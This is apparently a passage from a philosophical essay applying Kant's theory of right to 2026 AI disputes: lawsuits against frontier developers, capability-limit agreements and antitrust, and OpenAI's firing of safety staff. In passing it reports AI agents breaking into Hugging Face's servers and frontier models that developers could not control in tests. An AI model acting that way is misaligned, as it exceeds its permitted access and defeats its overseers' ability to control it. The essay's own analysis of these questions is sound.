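Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, a competitor. In 2024 he sued OpenAI in federal court, claiming that it had taken his donations for a charitable mission and then abandoned that mission. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, as well as Altman's removal from its board.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, which gave it legal force. Kant would have given the jury more power, because he thought a people should judge its members through fellow citizens chosen for each case (6:317).

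The result shows only that Musk waited too long to sue, not that OpenAI treated him properly. Such time limits fit Kant's theory better than they may seem to, since he defends a similar rule for property. He argues that nobody's holdings would ever be secure if an old claim could always be revived (6:292).

The trial also settled almost nothing about dangerous AI. Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert witness. TechCrunch reported in May that Gonzalez Rogers let him describe risks such as cyberattacks and misalignment, as well as the pressures of a race to build the most powerful AI. After OpenAI's lawyers objected, she kept his fears about human extinction out of open court. The limit was reasonable because the chance that AI kills everyone has no bearing on whether OpenAI deceived a donor. Even if Musk had won,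 the court wouldn't have decided whether reckless training wrongs the public.

### The plaintiff starts the case and the court decides it

A lawsuit is still an attempt to get someone coerced. If LASST wins and OpenAI ignores the order, a judge can fine the company until it obeys. Unlike a private enforcer, LASST only starts the process. It can't decide whether OpenAI broke the law, choose the penalty or collect it. OpenAI can call its own witnesses and appeal, and if it wins, LASST has to accept the result.

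A lawsuit in a public court deals with all three defects that Ripstein finds in the state of nature. The plaintiff relies on a law it didn't make, a judge decides whether the law applies, and public officers carry out the judgment. Kant therefore permits a careful developer to sue a reckless rival, but not to seize the rival's computers to get the same result.

Someone could object that a company could sue a rival just to delay it, because a lawsuit does damage long before a judge rules. It costs money, takes up executives' time and forces the defendant to hand over documents. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the end of Musk's case made it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public, and that Musk's own SpaceX was expected to go public soon.

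These burdens come from public rules that apply to every litigant, which is part of the answer. Judges can throw out weak cases early and penalise baseless ones, though a very rich plaintiff may not mind the penalties. A plan to sue only to spoil a competitor's share sale also fails Kant's publicity test, because it would work only if the company hid that aim from the judge.

Short of that kind of abuse, a competitor's self-interest doesn't invalidate its claim. A creditor who sues out of spite is still owed the money. If OpenAI had broken a duty to Musk and he had sued in time, he would have had a right to judgment however much xAI stood to gain. His motives are unlikely to be simple, since SpaceX's AI companies are defendants in the nonprofits' suit. Self-interest does affect how far a judge should believe a rival's evidence about the danger of the defendant's models, and it is a good reason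 not to let the rival draft the order.

Kant's theory limits what a competitor can sue over. If OpenAI's agents broke into Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could sue as the servers' owner. But being a competitor gives Anthropic no claim of its own when OpenAI endangers the public, so it could sue over that danger only if a law let it sue on the public's behalf.

### Who may bring the claim

Courts call this question "standing". A plaintiff normally has to show a loss of its own, and can't sue merely because someone is breaking the law.

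Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses, including car repair shops, over trivial breaches. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" to the break-in and gave three briefings about it. That may be enough for standing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted the same kind of loss from a doctors' group whose staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. Hours spent preparing the lawsuit didn't count. Federal courts are stricter, which is one good reason to sue in a state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for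 Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group can't give itself standing by spending money to oppose something.

People who fear for everybody's lives have to talk about staff hours, which is odd. Public nuisance law has an even stranger rule, which lets a private person sue only over an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Fewer private people can therefore sue as a danger becomes more universal, and extinction would injure everyone in the same way.

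Kant gives some reason to accept that rule, since a danger to everyone is a matter for whoever acts on everyone's behalf. A public official like Bonta can sue over a public nuisance without having lost any money. A private group can take on part of that job if the law allows it, under the conditions the law sets. Here the voters set the conditions themselves, which is about as close to an omnilateral will as a standing rule is likely to get. The drawback is that an attorney general may have political reasons not to sue, and under the nuisance rule nobody else may be able to.

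### Harm that has not happened yet

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful about suits to prevent an AI disaster. But the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop a practice that a company only proposes to engage in, and courts have sometimes acted against a danger before it injured anyone.

The best precedent may be *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1981. A company with a state permit was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine. Nobody had been hurt, but experts testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. The court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, saying that a court doesn't have to wait for a likely disaster to happen.

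In a separate opinion, Justice Howard Ryan went further, arguing that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before a court steps in. On his view, a 1% chance of killing everyone could be enough, even though a 1% chance of a bad smell wouldn't be. His rule would supply the threshold that the strongest Kantian argument for preventing extinction lacks. A court, unlike a rival developer, has the authority to apply such a threshold.

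The comparison also shows the weak point in the nonprofits' case. At Wilsonville the waste was already in the ground and engineers could test the soil, whereas the plaintiffs in San Francisco want to stop models that don't exist yet and whose dangers depend on safeguards nobody has designed. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the nonprofits have substantial evidence of real safety problems but a much harder case for this particular order. He points out that developers can control a system without fully understanding it, as with aircraft and medicines.

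His comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. The break-ins also show that developers have already lost control of some models. But to justify a freeze, the plaintiffs need evidence about how likely the next models are to cause far worse harm.

### Judges setting policy for an industry

Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that, at a discussion in California, the chief judge of the federal court for the state's northern district asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave AI to the courts. Kant would worry if it did, because a judge who has no rule to start from has to invent one. He compares the three branches of government to the steps of an argument (6:313). The legislature supplies the general rule, the executive commands people to follow it, and the court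 draws the conclusion for a particular case.

In LASST's case the rule is clear enough, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI broke it. The nonprofits rely on nuisance law, which is very general. That doesn't defeat their case, since Ripstein expects courts to give definite content to vague standards such as reasonable care, and judges have applied nuisance law to new industries for centuries. But even if dangerous AI systems are a nuisance, it doesn't follow that every more capable system is one, so the order they seek goes further than the rule supports.

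Courts have declined to make smaller decisions than this. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant was a nuisance to its neighbours but let it keep operating, provided the company paid them for the permanent damage. The plant had cost $45 million and employed over 300 people, and the judges thought they were not equipped to set air pollution policy. A strict Kantian should dislike the outcome, since it in effect let the company buy its neighbours' rights without their consent.

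An injunction would also bind only the defendants. A Chinese developer or an American start-up could go on training, and the court would have no general rule to apply to them. The developers can add that California's legislature already addressed catastrophic risk in SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. The plaintiffs can answer that a duty to publish a safety plan isn't permission to endanger people, and that SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

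Florida's request is easier to defend than the freeze. If a court finds that a company has repeatedly lost control of its models, an order to stop training new ones until an outsider has checked its safeguards addresses the wrong that the court found. The company can also get the order lifted by having its safeguards checked. A legislature should set the limits for the industry as a whole, and that may be more likely now that Democrats who want to regulate AI have won control of Congress.

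### If no court will hear the claim

If the judge dismisses the nonprofits' suit for lack of standing, a public court will have refused their request to protect people's lives without deciding whether those lives are in danger. The nonprofits could then fairly say that public right has a gap.

Kant knew that courts can't hear every just claim. In a passage on equity (6:234–235), he describes a servant whose yearly wages are paid in money that has lost value since the contract was made. Kant says the servant has a kind of right on his side, but no judge can enforce it because the contract didn't cover the loss. His claim belongs to "the court of conscience". Kant admits that this is a hard result, but he doesn't suggest that the servant may take the difference from his master.

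The objection to Kant is strongest here, because the plaintiffs could lose their lives and not just part of their wages. If a right is a title to compel, and no court will compel the developer before a catastrophe or can do so afterwards, then people's right to their lives looks empty. Kant says that people without a competent judge may force one another into a rightful condition (6:312), and a court's refusal to hear the case seems to put the plaintiffs back in that position.

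The refusal usually leaves other public routes open. A judge who rejects the nonprofits decides only that these plaintiffs may not bring this claim. Bonta can still bring his own claim, Florida's request is already before a judge, and an injured owner such as Hugging Face can sue for itself. A dismissal is also a decision by a court with authority over both sides, and people in the state of nature have no such court.

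The case is harder if the attorney general won't sue, the legislature won't act and every court turns the private plaintiffs away. That would leave a serious gap, and on Kant's view the state would be failing to give its people something it owes them. But if that failure entitled the developer's opponents to act on their own judgment, it would entitle the developer too, and the developer would have as much right to guard its data centre by force as they would have to storm it.

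So the gap gives the plaintiffs a strong claim against the state for a court that can hear them, but no authority over the developer. The state could provide such a court by, for example, widening the rule on standing that voters narrowed in 2004.

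## Agreements among developers to limit or exclude a rival

Developers can make promises to one another without waiting for a legislature or a court. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Kant has no objection to companies restraining themselves, but a problem arises when one company refuses to join and the others want to force it to.

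### The proposal and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people must also keep control of their own future. They propose two principles, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits on how much smarter AI can get may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each limit.

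They suggest perplexity as a yardstick, as Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and a lower score is better. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called this measure an excellent research tool. But he thinks it would be a poor limit by itself. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the score ignores.

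Some evidence supports his worry. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall. Ivanov says it is far from certain that this holds for the leading companies, but if it did, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that this is a fancy way of having no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but somebody would still have to fill those gaps.

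The two companies also describe the plan a little differently. Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits, while in Kaplan's account of Pachocki's idea, each lab would adopt the common limits individually. A company that only announces a limit can change its mind, but a valid contract would give the other companies a right to performance.

### When one developer refuses to join

If five developers promise not to train models past a certain limit until they can monitor them properly, and a sixth refuses, the sixth may well take the lead. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules partly so that cautious labs don't fall behind. Staff at several AI companies similarly wrote in a joint statement in July, reported by The Decoder, that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

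On Kant's account, the sixth developer does not wrong the other five by refusing to sign. It promised them nothing, and they had no right to the lead it might gain. If its training wrongs anyone, it wrongs the people whose lives it endangers, and it would wrong them just as much if the developer had signed an agreement whose limit was too lax.

Kant accepts that people can form private societies even in a state of nature, but no law requires them to join one (6:306). As Ripstein puts it in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a private association has only the powers that its members transfer to it. None of the five developers has the authority to decide how the sixth trains its models, so they cannot transfer that authority to an association.

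### Declining to deal

Each of the five could decide for itself to stop dealing with the sixth, by refusing to rent it computing power, license it software or buy its products.

This takes nothing from the sixth developer, which has no more right to another company's chips than the disappointed collectors had to the rare stamp. It doesn't matter whether a company refuses out of fear for humanity or out of spite. But the company must keep the contracts it has already made. If it has sold the sixth developer two years of computing time, it can't switch the machines off after one year unless the contract or a court allows it.

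American law starts from a similar principle. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court said that a business may choose whom it deals with if it isn't seeking a monopoly. Courts have made exceptions that require some monopolists to deal with others, and these could matter in AI because few companies make the most advanced chips.

### The dressmakers' boycott

The five could also agree to cut off the sixth. American dressmakers tried this in the 1930s against competitors who copied their designs and sold the copies for less. Neither patents nor copyright protected the originals, so the dressmakers organised a boycott through a trade group, the Fashion Originators' Guild of America.

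The U.S. Supreme Court described the Guild's boycott in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). Members registered their designs and refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies or wouldn't promise not to. Textile makers joined the boycott. The Guild sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies, and its own tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those who broke its rules.

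The Guild was powerful enough to make this work. Its members sold more than 38% of the women's garments sold in the United States at wholesale prices of $6.75 or more, and more than 60% of those at $10.75 or more. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, about 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. More than half signed only because Guild members threatened to stop selling to them.

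The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the Guild to stop. According to the summary of their argument in U.S. Reports' *Fashion Guild v. Trade Comm'n*, the Guild's lawyers replied that "style piracy" was a wrong and that the law should protect businesses from it. The Court unanimously ruled against them. Justice Hugo Black called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and ran its own tribunals to punish violations. He wrote that state law decided whether copying was a wrong, but that even if every state said it was, the Guild could not combine to suppress it in violation of federal law.

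Kant would reach the same result for a different reason. The Court was applying statutes that protect competition, and it worried that the public would lose the benefits. Kant has no theory of that kind, but he would agree that a dressmaker wronged by a copyist can bring a claim before a court and has no authority to try the copyist. Likewise, even if the sixth developer's recklessness wrongs everybody, the other five have no authority to judge it.

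### Is a boycott only many refusals added together?

If each of the five developers may refuse to deal with the sixth, it is hard to see why they may not all refuse at once. None of them takes anything from it by refusing, so together they take nothing either. This objection is especially awkward for a Kantian, because Kant doesn't measure a wrong by the size of the loss.

Part of the objection is correct. If all five separately decide after a break-in to stop supplying the sixth, it may go bankrupt without anyone having wronged it. The chips still belong to the five even if they agreed beforehand to withhold them. Threatening to withhold something one is free to withhold isn't force either, just as a baker doesn't coerce a customer by asking for money before handing over the bread.

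But refusals can together have an effect that none has alone, as Ripstein shows with land in *Force and Freedom*. Any landowner may keep a neighbour out, but if every owner around a man's house does so, he can't leave home without somebody's permission. Ripstein doesn't treat each owner's refusal as a wrong. His remedy is for the state to provide public roads. A developer that nobody will sell chips to is in a slightly similar position, though a company can't be physically confined. So a legislature has a reason to forbid joint boycotts, and once it has done so, companies that still boycott the sixth developer violate a right that the law has given that developer. Without such a law, calling the bare refusals a wrong would be too strong.

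Besides refusing to sell, the Guild also told shops what they could buy from others, judged whether they had obeyed, and kept up the boycott until they gave in. This amounted to enforcing its own law on people outside the Guild.

Pressure on suppliers has the same effect. Suppose the five developers buy 90% of a chipmaker's output and the sixth buys 2%. If the five tell the chipmaker to drop the sixth or lose their business, it will probably comply, even if it thinks the sixth is safe. The five have then decided for the chipmaker, as well as for themselves, whether to deal with the sixth. If they also agreed never to hire the sixth's former employees, they would be punishing people who may have joined it to make it safer.

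### Trying and fining the offender

The five developers can agree among themselves to inspections, a panel to hear complaints, and a payment for exceeding the limit. If a member won't pay, the others can ask a court to enforce the contract.

The panel has no such authority over the sixth developer. It may publish its opinion that the sixth's model is dangerous, and the sixth may ignore that opinion. If the panel "fines" the sixth $50 million, the sixth owes nothing. The sixth would pay only if the five forced it to, perhaps with a boycott, and they would then be making the accusation, judging it and enforcing the judgment in a dispute with their own competitor.

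Competitors can misuse safety rules too, which matters because a careful developer might argue that dress designs are trivial and that its panel would be protecting lives. In 1980 a private fire safety association was considering whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. Plastic pipes may have been dangerous, but packing the meeting could not establish whether they were.

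### What public approval would change

Congress could approve an agreement among developers in two ways. If it exempted the agreement from antitrust law, the five could limit their own training without fear of an antitrust suit, but the sixth would still have no duty to follow it. If it wrote the same limit into a statute, even word for word, the sixth would have to obey, because the limit would then come from the omnilateral will and not from its competitors.

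An exemption that also covered boycotts would give the five developers a public power. Kant would then require what he requires of other public powers, including a rule made by the legislature and a court that can hear the sixth developer.

Government approval isn't enough to make such an agreement lawful. A 1933 law let trade groups write codes of fair competition, which bound everyone in the trade once the president approved them. The Supreme Court struck that system down in *Schechter Poultry* (1935) because Congress had delegated its lawmaking power with hardly any guidance. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practising dentists controlled a state board that told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court refused the board immunity from antitrust law because the state wasn't actively supervising it. A public board run by engineers from the five developers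 would be open to the same objection.

OpenAI's position on this point is mixed. Lehane wants labs to start building voluntary standards "with or without government support", but he also says such standards should complement mandatory rules, and criticises the present system as "private governance".

### How antitrust law treats safety cooperation

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the "rule of reason", courts judge many agreements by whether they help or harm competition overall. Developers that share testing methods or warn one another about escaping agents probably face little legal risk. An agreement to hold back better models is riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

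An agreement to limit or exclude a rival may be illegal even if the developers mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition. Developers who defended their agreement by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

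AI users are suing four developers for agreeing to slow down. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Without a statute, Kant would probably say that subscribers who get a weaker model than they hoped for had no right to a better one. But a legislature can give them a legal claim that developers have to respect.

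AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to protect their market position. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But a company can consistently seek both regulation and an exemption if it wants the exemption as a stopgap until Congress acts. It would be more useful to ask what a slowdown agreement allows its members to do to outsiders.

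Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred that the government regulate AI in advance, which is the answer closest to Kant's. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers already have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests.

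Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter would help, but consumers could still sue.

The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so a developer can still slow down alone. It takes more legal risk if it announces that it will keep to a limit only while its rivals do. A court might treat that announcement as an offer and the rivals' compliance as acceptance.

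## Leaks by staff: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Outsiders often learn how a frontier developer handles danger only because an employee tells them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three such employees (two safety researchers and a programme manager) and accused them of mishandling sensitive information.

Leaking a secret isn't force, since it doesn't block, seize or break anything, so Kant's ban on private enforcement doesn't directly apply. If a leak wrongs the developer, it is because the employee broke a promise to keep quiet or took company property.

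### What OpenAI and the dismissed staff say

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models. OpenAI didn't name the group. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that some of the details were about how OpenAI's systems are built.

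The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each had a different story:

- Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.
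- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says senior people supported this work and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Jasmine Wang, the programme manager, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

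OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Later in October a more suspicious detail came out. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, which had also helped investigate the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). This is weak evidence, because people use that setting for ordinary privacy and it may have erased messages that would have cleared the employees. The three say they never gave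 OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

It remains unproven what the dismissed employees shared, who received it and whether any rule forbade it. If their account is right, nobody leaked anything, because an employee whose job is to brief an investigator keeps her promise by doing so. If OpenAI's account is right, they wronged the company even if they were trying to make AI safer.

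OpenAI is a party to this dispute and can't be its judge. It may dismiss employees it no longer trusts, as long as it respects their contracts and the laws against retaliation. But only a court could settle whether the employees broke their word. The phones belonged to the employees, so OpenAI needed their consent or a court order to search them.

### Staff who spoke to Axios, and a hidden recorder

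In November more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI talked to Axios. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), they said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it may hold back even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

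Much of this was opinion, which nobody needs an employer's permission to hold. The description of what unreleased models did in tests was more likely to be confidential. Yet Axios published no design details and did not name its sources, so neither company could easily have shown who had broken a promise.

Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that he had also been talking regularly with a member of the Saudi royal family, who hoped to hire him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. The charge is unproven. If it is true, he used the company's room to record conversations that nobody had shared with him, rather than passing on something OpenAI had entrusted to him. That would be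 a wrong even if he had wanted to expose recklessness.

### What whistleblower law protects

The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary product engineer may therefore not be protected, however much she knows.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. She may then tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone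 who uses it.

If a fired employee shows that a protected report contributed to the firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. California's general whistleblower statute covers far more workers and protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior. Because hacking is a crime, an employee who reported an agent's hacking could probably rely on that statute even if no one's life was in danger.

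Neither list includes journalists or private testers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock reserved judgement on the firings themselves. He thought the three would do better to argue that OpenAI punished them for warnings they gave inside the company, if they gave any that qualify.

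SB 53's list also leaves out foreign bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, a public authority with real expertise that an employee might privately tell about a dangerous model.

### Whether a contract can bind someone to hide a wrong

For Kant, telling people something doesn't by itself wrong anybody. A developer's right to its employees' silence is therefore an acquired right, based on contract. In a contract, he holds, one person acquires another's choice to perform a particular deed (6:271). An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement gives the company a claim on what she says about its work, and she can't withdraw that claim just because she comes to dislike the company.

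Nobody can validly promise what belongs to other people. A contract to break into Hugging Face would be void, because neither party has a right to Hugging Face's servers. A promise to conceal the break-in looks void for the same reason.

But concealing a wrong isn't the same as committing it. Kant recognises no general duty of right to volunteer information, so an employee who happens to know about a break-in might not violate anyone's right by saying nothing. If she is allowed to keep quiet, it is hard to see why she can't promise to keep quiet.

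A contract can't keep knowledge of a wrong from public authority or from the victim, though it may still require silence towards everyone else. A contract binds because a public court will enforce it in everyone's name. If the court enforced a promise to hide a wrong from the authorities, it would be using public power to shield the wrong from public power. It would also be helping to defeat the victim's right, which is a title to compel the wrongdoer, because victims can't compel a wrongdoer they have never heard of.

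This would have permitted an OpenAI employee to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach as soon as the security team recorded it, without waiting weeks for the company to do so. OpenAI would have had no rightful complaint against her.

Companies have reportedly tried to go beyond this limit. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally kept staff from reporting to regulators, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a senator's letter about the complaint. Any clauses that did this were void on Kant's principles as well as under American law.

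### Speaking as an employee and speaking to the public

In "What Is Enlightenment?", Kant uses "private" and "public" in a way that sounds backwards today. A clergyman makes a "private" use of reason, even before a crowd, because he speaks as the holder of an office entrusted to him, while a scholar makes a "public" use of it. An army officer mustn't argue about an order while on duty, but he may publish his criticisms of how the army is run. A citizen must pay his taxes but may write that they are unjust (8:37).

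By this division, Korbak's conversations with METR were a private use of reason, because he was speaking for OpenAI, which could limit what he said. The letter he and his colleagues published was a public use. It was about as close to Kant's model as anything in the case, since they signed it and argued from their own judgement. The Axios sources also wanted to reach the public, but Kant's scholar writes in his own name, and readers can't tell who these sources are or check their motives. A researcher who would lose her job for giving her name has an understandable reason to stay anonymous, and her anonymity doesn't wrong the company.

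Kant defends the freedom to give opinions. In his essay, an officer may say that the army's tactics are foolish, but Kant never says he may publish tomorrow's plan of attack. An AI researcher may likewise write that her company is moving too fast, and she can do so without revealing the design of its next model, but criticism without evidence is easy to dismiss.

Some people can't honestly stay in their posts. Kant says that a clergyman who thought his church's teaching contradicted true religion would have to resign (8:38). Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and then wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Riley (2026) recalls in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. Leike disclosed a judgement that people could understand without seeing a secret document.

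Kant himself once had to promise silence. In 1794 the Prussian king reprimanded him for his writings on religion, and Kant promised, as His Majesty's most loyal subject, to stop publishing on the topic. After the king died, Kant considered himself free of the promise and explained that he had called himself His Majesty's subject so that it would lapse at the king's death (7:10). Some readers find this a little sly, but it shows that he thought such promises were binding only as far as their terms reached.

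### Five recipients, ranked

The same document can go to very different people, and Kant's verdict depends on what each of them has authority to do with it. From the easiest disclosure to justify to the hardest, the order is:

1. A court. The employee must disclose what a judge orders her to, and may disclose what she needs for a claim of her own. No confidentiality agreement can override the court that enforces it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her if she puts trade secrets in a filing made under seal.

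2. A regulator. She may report what she reasonably believes to be a wrong, even if she promised not to. She doesn't have to be right, because the regulator will investigate and a court can decide. She should send what bears on the wrong and leave the rest of the company's files alone.

3. An outside tester. She may share whatever the developer has authorised, and anything more is usually a breach. METR has expertise but no authority over OpenAI. For Kant, breaking a promise to tell one expert is as much a wrong as breaking it to tell a million readers, so testers rank above the press only because developers invite them in. Korbak and his colleagues say OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation went on. If so, a good-faith mistake about the limits is a dispute for a court, and a long way from theft.

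4. The press. She may give her opinions and any facts that aren't confidential. Publishing secrets is normally a breach of contract by the employee, though not by the reporter, who promised the company nothing.

5. A competitor. She may not give it her employer's secrets, because it has no authority to judge her employer and every reason to use them for itself. The exception is a competitor that is itself a victim. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Google's servers, an OpenAI employee could tell Google so.

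That exception is a problem for the fourth verdict. If a contract can't oblige her to hide a wrong from its victims, and a reckless developer wrongs everyone by endangering them, then it seems she may always go to the newspapers.

An employee may sometimes leak to the public. But when a wrong threatens the whole public, the attorney general or another public official already has the job of acting for the victims, so telling that official normally counts as telling the public. If the official has had a fair chance to act and has done nothing, the case for silence towards the public is much weaker, and she may publish as much as people need to understand the danger. She does so at her own risk, like someone who pleads self-defence. If a court later finds that there was no wrong to expose, she is liable to the company for the breach.

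Richard De George reached a similar order of steps from a different starting point. In *Business Ethics* (1982), he held that an employee may go public if the firm threatens serious harm and she has already tried her superiors and other internal channels. In the "Right to Warn" letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). On Kant's view, both positions need qualifying, because serious harm doesn't justify going public unless there is also a wrong, and an employee whose internal complaint is ignored by executives should usually take it to a public official before a newspaper.

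Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that people must speak up mainly because their own work would otherwise make them complicit, rather than because of harm. This fits safety staff well. If a researcher writes the evidence that a model is safe and executives then leave out the tests it failed, on his account her silence would make her complicit in a way that a caterer who overheard them would not be. Kant would probably treat her obligation to go public as a duty of virtue, so nobody could force her to do it.

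Candice Delmas, in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), treats unauthorised leaks of state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism, which she thinks is sometimes justified. The label fits company leaks less well, because a vigilante enforces the law herself, whereas an employee who publishes a warning leaves others to decide how to respond. The label fits better if the employee posts thousands of unrelated files online to ruin the company, because she has then chosen a punishment herself.

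Publication can also create new dangers. AsiaOne's article, which Reuters reported, cited five people who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many sensitive projects. This information is useful to spies as well as regulators. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

### When a rival asks for the leak

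Suppose a careful developer suspects a reckless one and offers one of its engineers $500,000 for its safety test results. The engineer would break her contract by selling them, but the careful developer might seem to wrong nobody, because it isn't a party to that contract.

That can't be the whole answer, because public law gives trade secrets some protection against outsiders who obtain them improperly. A company that buys them is therefore taking something its rival has a right to keep from it. Courts have also long held people responsible for inducing others to break a contract. In *Lumley v. Gye* (1853), an English court let a theatre manager sue a competitor who had lured away a singer under contract to him.

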